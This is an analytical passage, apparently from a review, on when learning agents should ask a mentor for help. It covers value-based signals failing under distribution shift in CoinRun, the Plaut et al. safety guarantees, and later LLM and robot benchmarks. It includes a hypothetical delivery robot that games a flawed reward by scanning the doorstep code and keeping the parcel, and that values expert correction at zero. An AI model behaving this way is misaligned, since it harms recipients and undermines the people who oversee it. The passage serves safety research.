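Trinh and colleagues didn't test value-based signals, but a simplified version of the game shows why these would probably have failed too. Suppose the wall is ten steps away, the discount factor is 0.9, and the only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. When the coin is at the wall, an agent that is $d$ steps from it has a value of

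$$V(d) = 10 \cdot 0.9^{\,d-1}$$

This formula is correct whether $d$ is the distance to the coin or to the wall. Both interpretations make the same predictions in every training state, so they have the same Bellman errors there, and the training data give no reason to prefer either.

If the coin is moved to four steps away, collecting it is worth $10 \cdot 0.9^3 \approx 7.3$. An agent that has learned the distance $d$ to the wall, rather than to the coin, values running to the right at $10 \cdot 0.9^9 \approx 3.9$, although it will jump over the coin and earn nothing. Its value error is 3.9, but each step before the wall, including the jump over the coin, has a TD error of zero because the reward is 0 and $V(d) = 0.9\,V(d-1)$. The first nonzero TD error occurs at the wall, where the agent expects 10 and receives 0, after it has already passed the coin.

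The Bellman error of 10 at the wall, discounted over nine steps, accounts for the whole value error at the start, since $0.9^9 \cdot 10 \approx 3.9$. The identity linking the two errors still holds, but training did not include the transition that would have revealed the mistake.

Ensemble disagreement fails for a similar reason. If all the members use features that omit the coin, moving it doesn't change any of their estimates. An ensemble could help if some members learned to value the coin and others the wall, since they would then disagree about whether to jump over the coin. But training doesn't require this difference, and if the wall is easier to learn, all the members may learn to value it. The outputs of random priors that take the raw image as input would change when the coin moves, though perhaps only slightly because the coin is so small.

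Return variance doesn't help either. The run to the wall always earned 10 in training, so the agent learned a variance of zero for it. The game is therefore an example of state D, where the agent is confident in wrong estimates.

In CoinRun the reward is correct but the training levels are misleading, so the mistake becomes visible when the agent reaches the wall. If the reward is wrong, the mistake may never become visible. Suppose a delivery robot earns +10 for scanning the code on a doorstep, whether or not it leaves the parcel. It learns to scan the code and drive away with the parcel. After deployment it receives the +10 it predicted, so its TD errors remain zero. An expert would tell it to put the parcel down, but if that takes extra time, the advice lowers the return as the robot measures it. The robot would therefore compute a value of zero for the query, even with a perfect value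 function and perfect beliefs about the environment. To find this kind of failure, a tester has to judge success by something other than the training reward, such as whether the parcel arrived.

### Guarantees from asking in unfamiliar states

An agent can avoid these problems by ignoring value and asking for help whenever a state is unfamiliar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can guarantee safety. The paper's agent never observes a reward and learns only from the actions a mentor takes when asked. In each state, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm). The goal is for the agent to avoid catastrophe over $T$ steps almost as reliably as the mentor does, while asking on a share of steps that shrinks as $T$ grows.

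They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose the states are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into many short sections. In each section one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing the safe action in one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is slightly dangerous, and the danger shrinks as the sections get shorter. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the agent has to guess on at least 900,000 steps. If half of those guesses are wrong and each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

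A guarantee therefore needs further assumptions. The central one is local generalization, which means that the mentor's answer in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two states $s$ and $s'$

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

where $L$ is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. The agent must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where no mistake is irreparable.

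Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn reward. At each step, their algorithm works as follows:

1. A standard learning method proposes an action, based on the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent looks for the most similar state in which it asked because the state was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action.
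3. If that state is farther away than a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent asks and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. On a small random share of these steps it also asks, in order to improve the learning method.

If the agent makes a mistake without asking, the nearby answer limits the added risk to $L\varepsilon$, and the learning method limits the number of mistakes. With a suitable $\varepsilon$, the total added risk over $T$ steps falls to zero as $T$ grows, at a rate of about $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of state dimensions.

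Plaut and colleagues use the same bound to extend the result from safety to reward. They preserve the probability of reaching the right next states, just as they preserve the probability of avoiding catastrophe. A small deviation can reduce reward on every later step, so they multiply the added risk by about $T$. The expected total reward then falls short of the mentor's by at most about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero as $T$ grows. They compare the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, each on its own path, so the reward a robot loses by falling down the stairwell counts against it even if it behaves well at the bottom.

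The number of queries grows at the same rate. The table gives this rate for a million steps, leaving out constant factors.

| Dimensions of the state | Growth in queries | Queries in a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 32,000 |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | 100,000 |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | 534,000 |
| 100 | $T^{201/202}$ | 934,000 |

With 100 dimensions, far fewer than in a camera image, the agent would still ask on most steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of queries is barely sublinear in this case, so the share of steps with a query falls extremely slowly. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded answers could reduce this number. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a lot of computation.

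The algorithm would do well on the pure-noise probe, since a familiar coin toss triggers only the occasional random query. It would ask about both the decisive unknown and the irrelevant one, because its queries don't depend on whether the answer matters. It would probably miss the confident shift if the scene looked the same as before. The guarantee doesn't cover that case, because it assumes the mentor's policy stays the same, and here the mentor would switch doors in a state that looks identical.

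In CoinRun, whether the agent asks for help depends on how it measures distance. If it used its own internal features, a level with a moved coin might be no farther from its past experience than an ordinary level. The safe action would then differ between two states at almost zero distance, which violates local generalization. If the measure registered the coin's position, the agent would ask in time. Plaut and colleagues note that their algorithm needs perfect distances, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that building such a detector remains a major open problem. Their theorems therefore support asking in unfamiliar states, but a designer still has to test whether the agent recognizes those states.

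### Tests with language models and robots

Tests of value-based help requests under distribution shift are still rare. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small test in which agents can ask a language model for advice. Its query rule predicts the model's answer and accounts for whether the agent's controller would accept it, because rejected advice can't improve the return.

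In the pilot with a shift, some agents stored earlier answers and used safety certificates to decide when these were out of date. They took 150 episodes to recover, compared with 92 for agents that stored nothing, and made fewer new calls after the shift (1.0 against 1.6). The agents had used nearly all of their budget before the shift, so the result doesn't show which way of discarding old answers is best. The researchers plan to reserve part of the budget for after the shift, but have not yet tested this. Any test that combines a fixed budget with a late shift needs the same precaution, or it may measure only how early the agent ran out of queries.

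A test should also vary the expert. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the best rule doesn't always hand over where the agent is least certain, because the expert may do no better there. It also cites a 2020 result by Mozannar and Sontag that some common confidence-based objectives for training hand-over rules can fail to produce the best combination of agent and rule, even with unlimited data. A trained rule may therefore perform poorly because of its objective rather than its signal.

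Berthelot and colleagues suggest first measuring the expert's quality by dividing its return by the return an agent reaches without help. A pilot run of about a tenth of the full training can provide an estimate. If a pilot run is impossible, they recommend assuming the expert is weak. In their tests with experts that were badly tuned during training, methods that could fall back on the expert in every state performed best. When noise appeared only after deployment, a method that made small corrections to the expert's actions worked better. A query rule tested only with a flawless expert could therefore rank differently against other methods when the expert is realistic.

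Some recent robot systems don't use value estimates. *AutoIntervene* (2026) chooses between a robot's policy and a human operator using two scores, one for how well past images support the current situation and one for the risk of the proposed action. It sets thresholds from successful expert runs that the policy didn't train on, with separate thresholds for each direction of handover. Control changes only after several evaluations in a row agree. This prevents unnecessary handovers caused by brief fluctuations, but it also delays the request when the robot needs help. A test should therefore record when the score first crossed the threshold and the state in which the operator takes over.

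*DelegationBench* (2026) tests language-model agents on 156 scenarios in which they must decide whether to act or ask the user first. Three computer-science students provided the reference labels. The benchmark doesn't test value-based rules, but two of its findings also apply to them. First, a policy can score well while ignoring the fact that should change its decision. Testers can catch this with pairs of situations that differ only in that fact, as the irrelevant and the decisive unknown do. Second, every model tested asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging whether someone should ask, so a designer has to observe an agent carrying out tasks to learn when it will ask.
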